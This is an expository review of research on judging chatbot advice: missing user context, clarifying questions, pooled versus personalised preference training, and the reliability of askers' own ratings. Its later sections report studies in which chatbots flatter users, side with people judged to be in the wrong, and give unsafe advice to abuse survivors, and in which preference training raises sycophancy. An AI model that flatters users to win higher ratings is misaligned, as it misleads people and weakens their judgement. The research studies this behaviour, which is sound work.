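Missing facts may have more serious effects when people ask for advice. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks, "How can I get in shape for a big event?" The chatbot recommends a moderate calorie deficit and warns against eating fewer than 1,200 calories a day. This advice is reasonable for a healthy 27-year-old runner but could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has recently finished treatment for anorexia.

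The researchers wrote questions about health and personal finance that almost anyone might ask, modelling them on Reddit posts. People with professional experience in those fields wrote profiles of invented clients with low, medium or high vulnerability, each containing 14 facts, such as income and debts. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without seeing the profiles. Another AI model, o3, then scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for the person in a profile.

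Without a user profile, o3 scored the answers about 5 (safe). With the profile of a highly vulnerable person, it scored the same answers about 3 (somewhat unsafe). The drop was similar for all three chatbots and for both health and financial advice. For people of medium vulnerability, scores for health advice fell by up to a point, while those for financial advice changed little. For people of low vulnerability, scores stayed about the same or rose, so o3 wasn't marking answers down just because it had a profile to consider.

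Real users might mention the important facts themselves, which would make a separate profile unnecessary. To test this, Kempermann and colleagues had 100 regular chatbot users per topic rank the 14 facts by how likely they would be to include them in a request. Ten professionals per topic ranked the same facts by their importance for safe advice. On average, the two groups' top five lists shared 4.5 facts for health and 3.75 for finance. People therefore seem to have a good idea of which facts matter, at least when given a list. They may include quite different facts when unprompted, since many real requests appear to be underspecified.

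The researchers then added one, three or five of these facts to each question and collected new answers. For highly vulnerable people, scores rose from about 3 to almost 4. A gap of about one point remained between o3's scores with and without the full profile. Scores did not differ significantly between facts that users would disclose and facts that professionals considered important.

The remaining gap may exist because the questions left out nine of the 14 facts, because the chatbots failed to use the five they had, or both. Including all 14 facts would have helped to separate these explanations, but the study included at most five. The exact scores may also be inaccurate because nobody checked o3's judgments against those of human experts.

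The larger problem for this view is that no asker rated the answers. The 17-year-old might be delighted with the diet plan. An outsider who knew about the anorexia would then be a better judge of what was good for the asker than one who didn't, but would be further from the asker's rating. The study is evidence that facts about the user can change an evaluation a great deal, but it doesn't show whether they bring it closer to the user's own opinion.

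The results suggest that evaluators without a profile of the user imagine somebody fairly typical, so they misjudge atypical users most. Chatbots may make a similar assumption when they write answers. Malaviya and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how relevant GPT-4o's default answers were to different groups, and the answers seemed to fit Western, better-off, and young or middle-aged people best. Human ratings on the same scales correlated moderately with the AI ratings for age (0.65) and culture (0.53) but only weakly for economic situation (0.28), so the finding about economic situation is the least certain.

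### Asking the user

AI systems could get the missing facts by asking for them, as human advisers routinely do, but they mostly don't. Zhang, Bao and colleagues took detailed real requests and removed most of the information. For example, they shortened a request for a Japanese restaurant in Palo Alto, suitable for a business dinner at about $120 a head, to "Palo Alto Japanese food". On the vaguest versions, GPT-5.4 asked a question 10.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 8.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.6%. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) reports similar behaviour from AI agents that carry out long research tasks. They usually answered without recognising that anything was missing, and when they did, they tended to state an assumption and continue.

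Telling a model to ask more questions can make it ask needless ones too. With such an instruction, Qwen3.5-27B asked questions on roughly 47% of the vaguest requests, up from 2%, but also on roughly 43% of complete requests. After special training, it asked on 91% of the vaguest requests and 5% of the complete ones. The tests used a simulated user that gave facts from a fixed list when asked, so they show that models can learn when to ask, but not whether people like the results.

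#### Studies with people's own health questions

In two studies by Google researchers, people discussed their own concerns, so they didn't need invented context. For *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), Sayres, Hao and colleagues built a chatbot that asks about the user's situation. In an early trial, eight of ten participants preferred a version that spent several turns asking questions first over one that answered at once. In the main experiment, 130 people discussed a health question with both this chatbot and an ordinary one, in random order and without knowing which was which.

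The new chatbot asked a specific clarifying question in its first reply in 88% of the conversations that participants shared, compared with 8% for the ordinary one. Participants rated the new chatbot as more helpful, better tailored to their situation and better at understanding their goals. They also preferred its questions, though the ordinary chatbot seldom asked any. But when they compared the two directly, they had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency or which one they would use in future.

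The preference for helpfulness supports the idea that missing facts had made the ordinary answers worse. But the new chatbot also had a different layout, with answers in one column and questions in another, which may explain part of the preference. The researchers had adopted this layout after an earlier trial in which only one participant in ten directly answered the chatbot's questions. Some hadn't noticed the questions among the long answers, and one thought they were rhetorical.

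Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, in which 802 adults held 866 conversations with a chatbot to prepare for medical appointments. Some used a chatbot with minimal instructions, while others used a structured one, built on the same model, that gathered facts about their situation, explained what to expect and helped them draw up questions for the doctor. In surveys completed after 460 of the conversations, 73.8% of those with the structured chatbot felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of the others, and 74.0% were satisfied, compared with 62.0%.

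These differences in real askers' judgments are substantial, but the structured conversation did more than gather context. Its list of questions for the doctor might have helped just as much. Even clinicians who read whole conversations, including the information patients had shared, gave ratings that didn't correlate significantly with the patients' own. But the two groups were answering different questions, so this doesn't prove that the clinicians misjudged what patients wanted.

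#### Better answers or a feeling of being understood

People might rate an assistant's answer higher after it asks them questions because the answer fits them better, or because they feel that the assistant has listened. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found signs of both. The researchers gave 180 people everyday tasks, such as choosing a flat or planning a trip to New York. Participants could apply their own preferences, though the scenarios were not their own. Each task involved three smaller decisions, and the researchers had prepared answers to suit either of two preferences for each decision. For half the participants, the assistant first asked about two of the three preferences and followed the replies. Otherwise it picked between the prepared answers at random.

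On seven-point scales, participants' average satisfaction was 5.3 with questions and 4.9 without, and their average rating of how well the assistant understood what mattered was 5.4 with questions and 4.9 without. Usefulness ratings did not differ significantly. Participants asked for changes to suit their preferences in 11% of cases with questions and 19% without. That drop is fairly direct evidence that the questions supplied missing context, since it concerns what people wanted changed and not just how they felt.

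The questions also made people less careful. Two of every three answers contained a deliberate mistake, such as a two-week wait for a lock that had to be fitted within a week. After answering questions, participants spent less time reading and accepted 52% of these flawed answers unchanged, compared with 39% otherwise. Higher satisfaction therefore does not reliably show how much the extra facts improved an answer.

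Many of the missing preferences were probably weak, so an outsider who didn't know them would have lost little by guessing. If the AI asked no questions and chose at random between two options for each of a participant's three preferences, it would get an average of 1.5 wrong, and seven answers in eight would get at least one wrong. Yet participants asked for a change of this kind in only 19% of cases. Some may not have thought it worth the trouble, especially as they would never live in the flat or take the trip.

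## The view that most preferences are shared and the rest is hard to separate from noise

Nearly everybody would turn down a wedding toast that gets the groom's name wrong or lasts twenty minutes. On this view, people agree in the same way about most of what makes an answer good, and their remaining disagreements come from minor differences in taste and careless ratings, which are very hard to tell apart. In the model of a single rating, shared quality differs greatly from one answer to another, taste and context differ little from person to person, and much of the disagreement between two people is noise. Improving answers for everyone would then bring most of the available benefit, and a *personalised model*, one that adjusts its answers to data about a single person, would add little.

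The position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues against this view. It says that training on averaged preferences serves an "average user" who may not exist, and produces answers that satisfy everyone only partly. How serious this is depends on how far people's preferences are from the average. Researchers can test that by building a model for each person and checking whether that person prefers it to one built for everybody.

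### Why a split vote is ambiguous

Pooled models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model of choice, which *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) sets out as the standard starting point. It gives each answer to a request a score *r*, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

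When two answers have equal scores, each has a probability of one half of being chosen, and a larger difference in scores makes the choice more certain. The scores are the same no matter who is choosing.

Suppose 70 out of 100 people choose the warm wedding toast over the dry one. The model fits the same score difference, ln(70/30) or about 0.85, whether 70 people always prefer warm toasts and 30 always prefer dry ones, or all 100 have the same mild leaning and choose the warm toast 70% of the time. In the first case, a chatbot that always writes warm toasts will disappoint the same 30 people every time. Knowing who they are would solve that problem, but knowing who is asking would not help in the second case, because everyone has the same leaning.

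Only repeated choices by the same people can distinguish these cases, and it takes many. If someone with no preference chooses at random between a warm and a dry draft seven times, there is a one in eight chance that they will pick the same kind at least six times. A researcher who checked six unrelated features this way, including ones such as humour or length, would find at least one apparent preference in more than half of such people.

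The same problem affects claims that individuals rank AI models very differently. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) compares the overall ranking of models on Chatbot Arena with rankings for 115 of its active users. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall one was only 0.04 using Bradley–Terry scores, but 0.43 using Elo ratings.

Both figures come from the same users' votes, so much of the difference between them must come from the method. Bradley–Terry scores can be extreme when votes are few. A model that has won its only contest gets an infinite score unless the researcher limits it, whereas an Elo rating changes by a limited amount after each vote. The correlation of 0.04 therefore may not mean that the overall ranking is almost useless for predicting what an individual likes.

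Noise also lowers the correlation under either method. If only a fifth of the variation in users' personal scores would recur with a fresh set of votes, the expected correlation would be at most √0.2, or about 0.45, even if every user agreed perfectly with the overall ranking. Users also asked about different topics, and some models are better at some topics than others. The low correlations are therefore weak evidence that people want different answers to the same request.

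### The PRISM-X experiment

The best test so far of pooled against personalised models is *PRISM-X*. In September 2025, about two years after PRISM's participants had rated chatbot replies, 530 of them from 52 countries returned to compare four models:

- The base model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that its developer, Meta, had already trained on general preference data.
- The pooled model was the base model with further training on everybody's PRISM ratings.
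- The personalised model had further training on the same ratings, together with a record of who gave each one.
- The prompted model had no further training but received a written description of the participant. This contained either demographic details alone or those details and a summary of the participant's earlier preferences and conversations. Some participants had a larger Llama model in this role.

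Participants held the three kinds of conversation used in PRISM (unguided, about their values, and about something controversial) and a new kind about their emotional wellbeing, which tested whether the training carried over to a new subject. They wrote their own opening message and saw all four replies side by side, in random positions and under labels such as "Model A". They picked their favourite reply, talked with all four models for at least two minutes, and then ranked and rated the conversations, so every judgment came from the person who had asked.

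#### How the personalised model learns about each user

The researchers trained the pooled model by direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to write the replies people preferred and less likely to write those they rejected. Write *x* for the request, *y*₁ for the preferred reply and *y*₂ for the rejected one. Let π be the probability that the model being trained gives to a reply, and π₀ the probability that the base model gave it. The training tries to make this quantity as small as possible, averaged over all comparisons:

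L = −log σ( β log[π(*y*₁|*x*) / π₀(*y*₁|*x*)] − β log[π(*y*₂|*x*) / π₀(*y*₂|*x*)] ).

Each ratio is a reply's current probability divided by its probability before training. The constant β, here 0.5, controls how far the model moves from its starting point. Before training, both ratios are 1 and L is log 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one, the expression inside σ becomes 0.5 × (log 2 − log ½) = 0.69, and L falls to 0.41. The formula has no term for who made the choice.

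The personalised model uses the same formula but replaces π(*y*|*x*) with π(*y*|*x*, *u*), where *u* identifies the user. A language model turns each piece of text into a vector, or list of numbers, before processing it. The personalised model places ten extra vectors in front of the user's message. It learns them from the user's ratings, so they can capture preferences the user has never put into words.

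To share information between users, the model builds each person's extra vectors, *e*, from ten common components:

*e* = *w*₁*V*₁ + *w*₂*V*₂ + … + *w*₁₀*V*₁₀.

The components *V* are the same for everybody, and only the ten weights *w* belong to the individual. Two people whose ratings follow similar patterns should end up with similar weights. The training objective is then

0.5 × L(user's own vectors) + 0.5 × L(generic vectors).

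The generic half trains the model on what people like in general, much as in the pooled model, so it can answer a new user.

#### Results

| Model | Chosen as best first reply | Average rating compared with base (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.78 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | 0 |
| Prompted with user information | 17.7% | −3.61 |

Participants rated the personalised model 1.46 points higher than the pooled one. By this measure, the pooled model achieved three-quarters of the personalised model's gain over the base model without information about who gave which ratings. In the final rankings, participants placed the personalised model above the pooled one in 51% of pairings (95% confidence interval 49% to 53%) and above the base model in 59%.

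Even the small advantage is uncertain. The difference in ratings was statistically significant, but the difference in first choices narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests, and the difference in rankings was far from significant. Technical faults also interrupted about 7% of conversations and affected the pooled model most. When the researchers left out the affected conversations, trials or participants, the difference in ratings fell to between 0.4 and 0.9 points. The difference in first choices stayed about the same when they left out whole trials or participants, and roughly doubled when they left out only the affected conversations.

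The researchers saw no sign that pooled training on people who want contradictory things produces a compromise that pleases nobody, and their result is good evidence against that claim. They suggest that most users benefit from preferences they share. The result may understate how much is shared, because Meta's general training had already given the base model some of what most people like.

Information about users could still be useful despite the prompted model's poor result. That model's replies were the shortest, and small open models may make poor use of a profile. The researchers expect prompting to work better with the strongest models.

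#### The effect of length

Much of the shared preference seems to have been for longer replies. First replies averaged 306 characters from the base model, 355 from the pooled and personalised models, and 262 from the prompted model. The odds that a participant would choose a reply rose by 57% with each extra 100 characters.

By a rough calculation from these figures, 49 extra characters alone would multiply a model's odds against the base model by 1.57^0.49, or 1.25. The actual multipliers were 1.31 for the pooled model and 1.46 for the personalised one. For the prompted model, length alone would give 0.82, and the actual multiplier was 0.80. Length could therefore account for most of the pooled model's lead in first choices and nearly all of the prompted model's deficit.

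The researchers' own statistical adjustment produced a similar result. When they controlled for length, the pooled model's lead over the base model shrank a great deal, while the personalised model kept a significant lead. They conclude that personalisation did more than make replies longer. The pooled and personalised models wrote first replies of about the same length, so length is unlikely to explain the gap between them.

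This weakens the case for the shared view a little. Pooled training may have captured most of the benefit because the main thing to learn was simply that people who get replies of about 50 words would like slightly longer ones. But participants shared other preferences too. Among replies of equal length, they gave higher ratings to those that an AI grader scored as more specific. They also gave higher ratings to flattery, so a widely shared preference can be a poor guide to quality.

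#### Subjects of conversation and changes over time

The advantage of the two fine-tuned models over the base model did not differ significantly between the four kinds of conversation. It also appeared in conversations about emotional wellbeing, which suggests that people want some of the same things from a reply about stress as from one about politics.

These tests compared each model with the base model, so they don't directly show whether personalisation matters more for some subjects. The estimates imply that the personalised model's lead over the pooled one was about −0.3 points in unguided conversations, 1.6 on wellbeing, 1.8 on values and 2.7 on controversies. A larger benefit on divisive subjects is plausible, but each estimate has a margin of error of roughly 2.6 points, so the apparent pattern could easily be chance.

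The researchers also showed participants the instructions each had written in 2023 for an ideal AI system. Of the 530, 92% agreed or strongly agreed that the text still represented their preferences, even though the share using AI models daily had risen from 5% to 32%. Nearly half edited the text when invited to, mostly making small changes.

This makes it harder to explain the small benefit of personalisation by changing tastes. It doesn't show how much people differ, because a wish for accurate and polite answers can last for years and be shared by nearly everyone. People may also tend to agree with something they know they wrote.

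### Tailored answers and hired judges

Tailoring could also fail because most facts about a person are irrelevant to most requests. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, tested this with facts, such as "user is a Java developer", that an AI model had extracted from real people's chatbot conversations. They paired the facts with 41 requests from another collection and asked three hired annotators which facts should affect the answer.

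Each annotator marked only about 20% of the facts as relevant, even though an AI model had already removed pairings of users and requests that seemed to have fewer than two relevant facts. AI models marked 40% to 60% of the same facts as relevant. In one case, a model marked a user's creativity as relevant to a simple factual question.

Zhang, Liu and August then had five AI models write answers using only the facts that most annotators considered relevant. The same annotators compared each tailored answer with a generic one on a five-point scale. In 54.6% of cases, they preferred the generic answer or had no preference. On average, they slightly preferred the tailored answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but preferred the generic answers for two of the open models.

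These results fit the view that a good general answer is hard to improve on, but they are weak evidence about what askers prefer. The annotators were outsiders, and the people whose facts the models used neither wrote the requests nor saw the answers. An outsider can see that a Java example suits a Java developer, but not whether this developer is tired of Java. The annotators' ratings also had a correlation of only about 0.33 with one another. Zhang, Liu and August say that, ideally, users should judge the answers personalised for them.

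AI judges scored the tailored answers higher than the annotators did. Some of the open models gave higher scores to answers that mentioned a fact about the user, as in "Given your interest in machine learning", while such mentions made almost no difference to the annotators. Studies that use AI judges may therefore overstate the benefit of personalisation.

### Predicting a person's choices

Another approach is to test whether a person's past choices help predict their next one. If they do, the person must have lasting preferences. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) ran this test with 854 real users of Chatbot Arena and PRISM, most of whom had judged answers to their own messages.

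In their method, an AI model suggests a reason for each of some past choices by a user. It keeps the reasons that best predict the user's other choices and turns them into a short description of what the user likes. A reward model, which scores answers as a stand-in for a human rater, then receives this description, sometimes with examples of the user's choices. The researchers compared this model with a pooled reward model that had no information about individuals.

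The table shows how often each reward model correctly predicted which of two answers a user had preferred. Guessing would score 50%. The personalised figures are for the version that used only the description, except for the 8-billion-parameter result for Chatbot Arena, which also used examples. Adding the examples raised that result from 67.25%.

| Size of model | Arena, pooled | Arena, personalised | PRISM, pooled | PRISM, personalised |
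|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 69.01% | 69.01% | 61.66% | 61.53% |
| 8 billion | 68.31% | 69.72% | 64.29% | 63.11% |
| 70 billion | 71.48% | 72.18% | 63.50% | 64.03% |

The personalised model scored higher than the pooled model in three of the six comparisons, by 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points. The margins of error were about 5 points for Chatbot Arena and 1.7 for PRISM, so these differences could be due to chance. Three older methods of personalisation scored below the pooled model every time, although they had less training data.

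The choice of test cases makes this more striking. Ryan and colleagues kept only requests that an AI model rated as suitable for personalisation, and pairs of answers on which five AI judges tended to disagree. This should have removed many cases where one answer was plainly better and kept those where personal preference could decide. But judges also disagree when two answers are about equally good, and a user may then choose almost at random.

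#### Room for better predictions

The pooled models still failed to predict over a third of the PRISM choices. Supporters of the shared view would attribute much of this to noise, but nobody had the users judge the same pairs again, so the amount of noise is unknown.

Data from other tasks give a rough estimate of this noise. In the language tasks that Abercrombie and colleagues tested, people contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time. If each judgment departs from a person's settled opinion with probability *e*, two judgments of the same item conflict with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*), which equals 0.25 when *e* is about 0.15. A model that always predicted people's settled opinions would then match about 85% of their choices, roughly 20 points above the pooled models' accuracy on PRISM.

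The real limit is probably lower, because Ryan and colleagues selected difficult pairs. Some of the shortfall may also come from shared preferences that the pooled models failed to learn. But these data don't rule out substantial personal preferences that the personalised models didn't detect.

#### Answers that differ on personal criteria

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on pairs of answers that differ on exactly the points that matter to an individual. They took 2,830 questions from an existing collection, each asked by a different user and accompanied by criteria based on what that user needed. For each question, an AI model wrote one answer that met the criteria and another that deliberately avoided them. Without seeing the criteria, the reward models had to pick the answer that met them.

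The best reward model had no information about the user and was right in 72% to 76% of cases, depending on the subject. That is about halfway between guessing and the 98% to 99% scored by an AI model that was given the user's criteria. Ma and colleagues attribute this result to an overlap between personal and general criteria. For example, one user's list included communication with a supervisor, which is sensible advice for almost anyone with a problem at work.

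The other half matters more for this debate because it shows that general standards can miss a good deal when answers differ on personal criteria. But ordinary pairs of answers seldom differ so sharply. Human annotators also rated the rejected answers slightly less helpful, with average scores of 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5, compared with about 4.9 for the others. Some of the reward models' success may therefore have come from detecting this difference in general quality. The benchmark is also better evidence about missing context than about lasting taste, because its criteria concerned what someone needed from one particular question.

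### Whether small gains mean small differences

A personalised model can fail to help because people are very similar, or because it has learned little about how they differ. Suppose the model in the PRISM-X experiment learned a tenth of each participant's preferences, and its benefit was proportional to what it learned. A gain of 1.46 points would then imply that full knowledge was worth about 15 points, more than twice the personalised model's lead over the base model. If the model had learned nearly everything, full knowledge would be worth little more than 1.46 points. We can't tell from the experiment which case is closer to the truth.

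The model probably learned only a small part, because it had ratings from about six conversations per person, and the short replies people rated were often too similar to show what they would have chosen from a wider range. It also had to represent each person's preferences with just ten weights. The model's size matters too, because a small model might learn that somebody likes dry humour but still be unable to write a good joke. Personalising a stronger model, GPT-4o, worked better in the earlier experiment with 28 volunteers, but that study didn't compare it with a pooled model.

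More data does seem to help. When Ryan and colleagues gave an untrained AI judge 2 to 15 of a Chatbot Arena user's past choices, its accuracy rose by almost 0.8 percentage points with each extra choice. Most users in their data had supplied fewer than 25 choices, whereas a commercial chatbot could collect hundreds. Some of the improvement may have come from learning what Arena users like in general, which the judge could have learned equally well from a stranger's choices. Still, the trend gives no reason to think personalisation had reached its limit.

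The pooled model may also have personalised its answers to some extent. *PRISM-X* notes that people with different preferences tend to ask about different things. Someone who asks how to pray after a bereavement probably wants a reply that takes faith seriously, and a pooled model can learn this from the request alone. If participants returned to the same subjects after two years, the pooled model could have served quite different preferences without any information about who was asking. The gap would then be small because people's messages already reveal much of what they want, rather than because everyone wants the same thing.

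The unexplained variation was large enough to hide large differences between people. After the researchers accounted for the model, the kind of conversation, technical faults and how generous each participant was, ratings still had a standard deviation of about 22 points. This remaining variation includes noise, the luck of getting a good or bad reply, and any personal preferences the analysis missed.

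Supporters of the shared view can answer that several methods of personalization have produced only small gains, and that if critics blame the method each time, no result could refute them. This is fair, but the results are less independent than they look. The PRISM-X models and half of the reward-model comparisons relied on the same PRISM ratings, and all of them had little data per person. The results support the practical conclusion that a developer with a few dozen ratings from each user will probably gain most by improving answers for everyone. They are weaker evidence that most preferences are shared.

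PRISM-X would have shown more clearly how much people themselves differ if participants had also re-rated some replies a few weeks later and tried the personalised model with another participant's vectors.

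## The view that a user's own rating can be a poor standard for advice

Someone who has fallen out with a friend asks a chatbot who was in the wrong. The chatbot blames the friend, and the asker gives the reply the highest rating. An outsider who reads the same exchange thinks the asker owes the friend an apology and rates the reply lower. The views discussed so far would attribute the different ratings to taste, a missing fact or a careless click. On the view in this section, the asker may simply be mistaken, because people like to be agreed with and usually rate advice before they know how it turns out.

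In the model of a single rating, the context variance *c* includes both such mistakes and private facts. A study could separate the two by telling outsiders everything the asker knows. With the invented figures from earlier, if the expected squared difference then fell from 1.5 to 1.2 instead of 1.0, the remaining 0.2 would have to come from something other than facts, such as the pleasure of hearing that one is right. Experiments so far have addressed this less directly.

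### Advice about personal conflicts

Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery *sycophancy*. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on its effects, with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Reddit users had blamed the poster, while GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Participants read a reply that either defended the poster or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot instructed either to support or to condemn their actions.

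The table shows how much the agreeing replies changed people's answers, compared with the disapproving ones, on seven-point scales.

| | Imagined quarrel, first experiment | Imagined quarrel, second experiment | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Belief that they were right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

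Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the imagined quarrel. About 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeing one.

Each imagined quarrel came with an outside verdict. Replies that agreed with participants moved them away from that verdict, but participants rated those replies higher. These participants were judging answers to a stranger's post, yet they favoured agreement at least as much as people discussing their own conflicts did. A hired rater who tries to see things from the asker's point of view may therefore reward flattery too. If so, the asker's error wouldn't show up as a difference between the asker's and the rater's ratings.

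No outsider judged who was right in the real conflicts. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in a preprint of the same title that they deliberately asked for ambiguous, low-stakes disputes. They told the disapproving chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. Someone who had behaved well would be right to give it a low rating. They did not include a neutral chatbot, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. The 0.46-point difference in quality ratings therefore reflects both a liking for flattery and fair objections to undeserved blame.

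Participants' descriptions of the chatbots are better evidence of a mistake. People often called the agreeing chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest", and they mentioned objectivity about as often when describing the disapproving one. Neither was objective, because each was set to agree or disapprove before the user typed anything. The agreeing chatbot would have backed anyone, so its support was no evidence that a user was right, yet it made people more confident. This was an error regardless of who was really to blame.

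Ordinary chatbots often take the user's side as well. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, released in 2025 or earlier, on 2,000 posts by people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

### Traits that users reward

If users reward flattery, training on their ratings should produce more of it. In a letter about these experiments, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng argues that optimising for user satisfaction may push models to agree even when disagreement would serve people better. *PRISM-X*, the experiment that compared pooled and personalised models, provides some evidence. The AI model GPT-5.4 scored the replies from 1 to 10 on four traits: specificity (concrete, tailored content), relationship-seeking (acting as a companion, for instance by claiming shared experiences), sycophancy, and opinionatedness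 (willingness to take a clear position).

The researchers then estimated how much each trait added to a participant's rating out of 100, holding the other traits and reply length constant. Multiplying this estimate by how much training changed that trait gives a rough idea of what the trait contributed.

| Trait | Change after preference training | Rating points per point of the trait | Rough contribution |
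|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | no clear effect | about 0 |

Specificity contributed slightly more than sycophancy and relationship-seeking combined. Users therefore reward real merits as well as flattery when they rate answers, and a developer who ignored their ratings would lose the merits along with the flattery.

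The sycophancy figures depend on an AI grader that had no independent knowledge of the users' lives. It could recognise praise and agreement, but often couldn't tell whether the user deserved them. Its scores hardly changed when the researchers repeated the grading, so it was consistent, but it could still have been wrong. The figures are also correlations, so people may have liked a reply for some other quality that tends to accompany flattery.

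The evidence on warmth is mixed. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues randomly varied whether replies sounded like a close friend or a machine, and the friendly style had no reliable effect on ratings of quality. This result and the PRISM-X result may both be right, because relationship-seeking involves more than a friendly tone and PRISM-X participants had longer conversations in which a bond could form.

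Replacing users with AI raters would not necessarily help. In PRISM-X, GPT-4o also played the part of each participant, and these simulated users favoured sycophantic replies about as strongly as real people did. Of the four traits, they valued only relationship-seeking differently, giving it less weight. They differed much more from real people in how the order of the models affected them. When they held the conversations themselves, they ranked the first model they saw as best about six times as often as the last, while real people's choices hardly depended on position.

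### The effect of expectations

Users may also judge an answer by what they have heard about the system that wrote it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each use one of six AI models to create an image, draft a job application message and invent funny acronyms. Participants first read a page that either described their model accurately or presented it as a stronger or weaker model from the same company.

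Before using a model, people who had read a description that oversold it rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 among those whose description undersold it. After three tasks, the gap was smaller but still present. The description had no detectable effect on the quality of the finished work, though stronger models produced better work.

Morabito and colleagues used two questionnaires to examine what predicted changes in people's opinion of their model. Both whether the model had met expectations (standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50) and growth in the participant's own confidence (0.47 and 0.36) were strong predictors. The coefficients for the quality of the work, −0.01 and 0.11, were indistinguishable from zero.

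Quality may matter more than those last two figures suggest, because the study measured it poorly. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores had a correlation of about 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed no better with one another. Such noisy scores would weaken any measured link between quality and people's opinions. For the acronyms, there may not have been much shared quality to measure, since a participant could reasonably enjoy a joke that a judge didn't find funny. The description affected people's behaviour most in the acronym task, but everyone did that task last, so the reason could be the task's openness or the time they had already spent with the model.

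Labels can affect ratings of a single answer too. In the second of the imagined-quarrel experiments, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. The reply was identical, but people rated its quality 0.64 points higher when they thought a person had written it. The label didn't change how far the reply swayed their view of the quarrel.

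Everyday users know which AI product they are using, while a hired rater may not. Users' expectations of the product could then widen the gap between asker and outsider, even if neither knows more about the request than the other. PRISM-X avoided this problem by hiding the models' names.

### Expert judgments of advice

Experts may notice errors that users miss. Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, studied questions from people whose partners used technology to spy on or harass them. Two researchers with relevant expertise checked 268 answers from four chatbots against trusted sources and found 86% of them inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe. In 21 cases, for example, a chatbot recommended a VPN as protection against spyware, account hijacking or online harassment, but a VPN hides a device's internet address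 and prevents none of these.

The researchers also asked 114 people who had experienced such abuse how confident they would feel following the advice and how difficult that would be. These participants rated the 22 answers that the experts considered perfect no differently from the rest. They gave the best average ratings to Aimee, a chatbot designed for abuse survivors, although the experts judged 74% of its answers unsafe, the highest share of the four.

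The study shows that advice people rate as easy to follow can still be unsafe, so a developer who collected only ratings of ease could end up promoting dangerous advice. It doesn't show that the survivors thought bad advice was accurate. Installing a VPN is easy, so a person could be confident of managing it and still doubt that it would help. With only 22 perfect answers, the study could also have missed a real difference. And although the survivors had relevant experience, they were judging answers to other people's questions rather than their own.

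Professional raters also have biases. In *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026), 161 teachers, coaches, counsellors and human resources staff compared replies to posts on a Reddit forum about self-discipline. They preferred replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 to the top-voted Reddit comments. Their preference for the AI replies was stronger when the researchers asked which reply would do the most good over the following months.

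In a follow-up, 49 similar raters compared replies that an AI had edited. They preferred human comments that the AI had revised on its own as the best replies overall, but favoured AI replies revised in the same way for long-term benefit. The human comments revised by the AI alone averaged 317 words, while a version revised using professionals' feedback averaged 120 words and came last on both measures. The longer comments may have contained better advice, but the raters may also have rewarded length, as the PRISM-X participants did.

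None of these raters had written the posts, and nobody checked whether the advice worked, so their forecasts of long-term benefit were untested. The study is evidence that professionals can like AI advice, but not that they would choose advice better than the people who asked for it.

### The case for trusting the asker

Much of this research also supports the opposite view. In their comments, the abuse survivors mentioned fear of retaliation 72 times. One wrote that getting her own phone plan would be difficult while her spouse paid the bills, and might start an argument about why she wanted it. The experts knew that such changes can provoke an abuser, and they marked answers down for not warning about it. But whether a step is safe in a particular home may depend on things that only the person living there knows. Similarly, the safety ratings in an earlier section changed once the evaluator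 had a profile of the user. Prakash and colleagues asked survivors to judge whether advice was practical because they believed experts could not.

Experts can also ask for the wrong things. Experts in the abuse study penalised answers for leaving out relevant information, while survivors complained 71 times that the answers were overwhelming. One answer was already 692 words long, and adding everything the experts wanted might have made it more complete but less likely to help.

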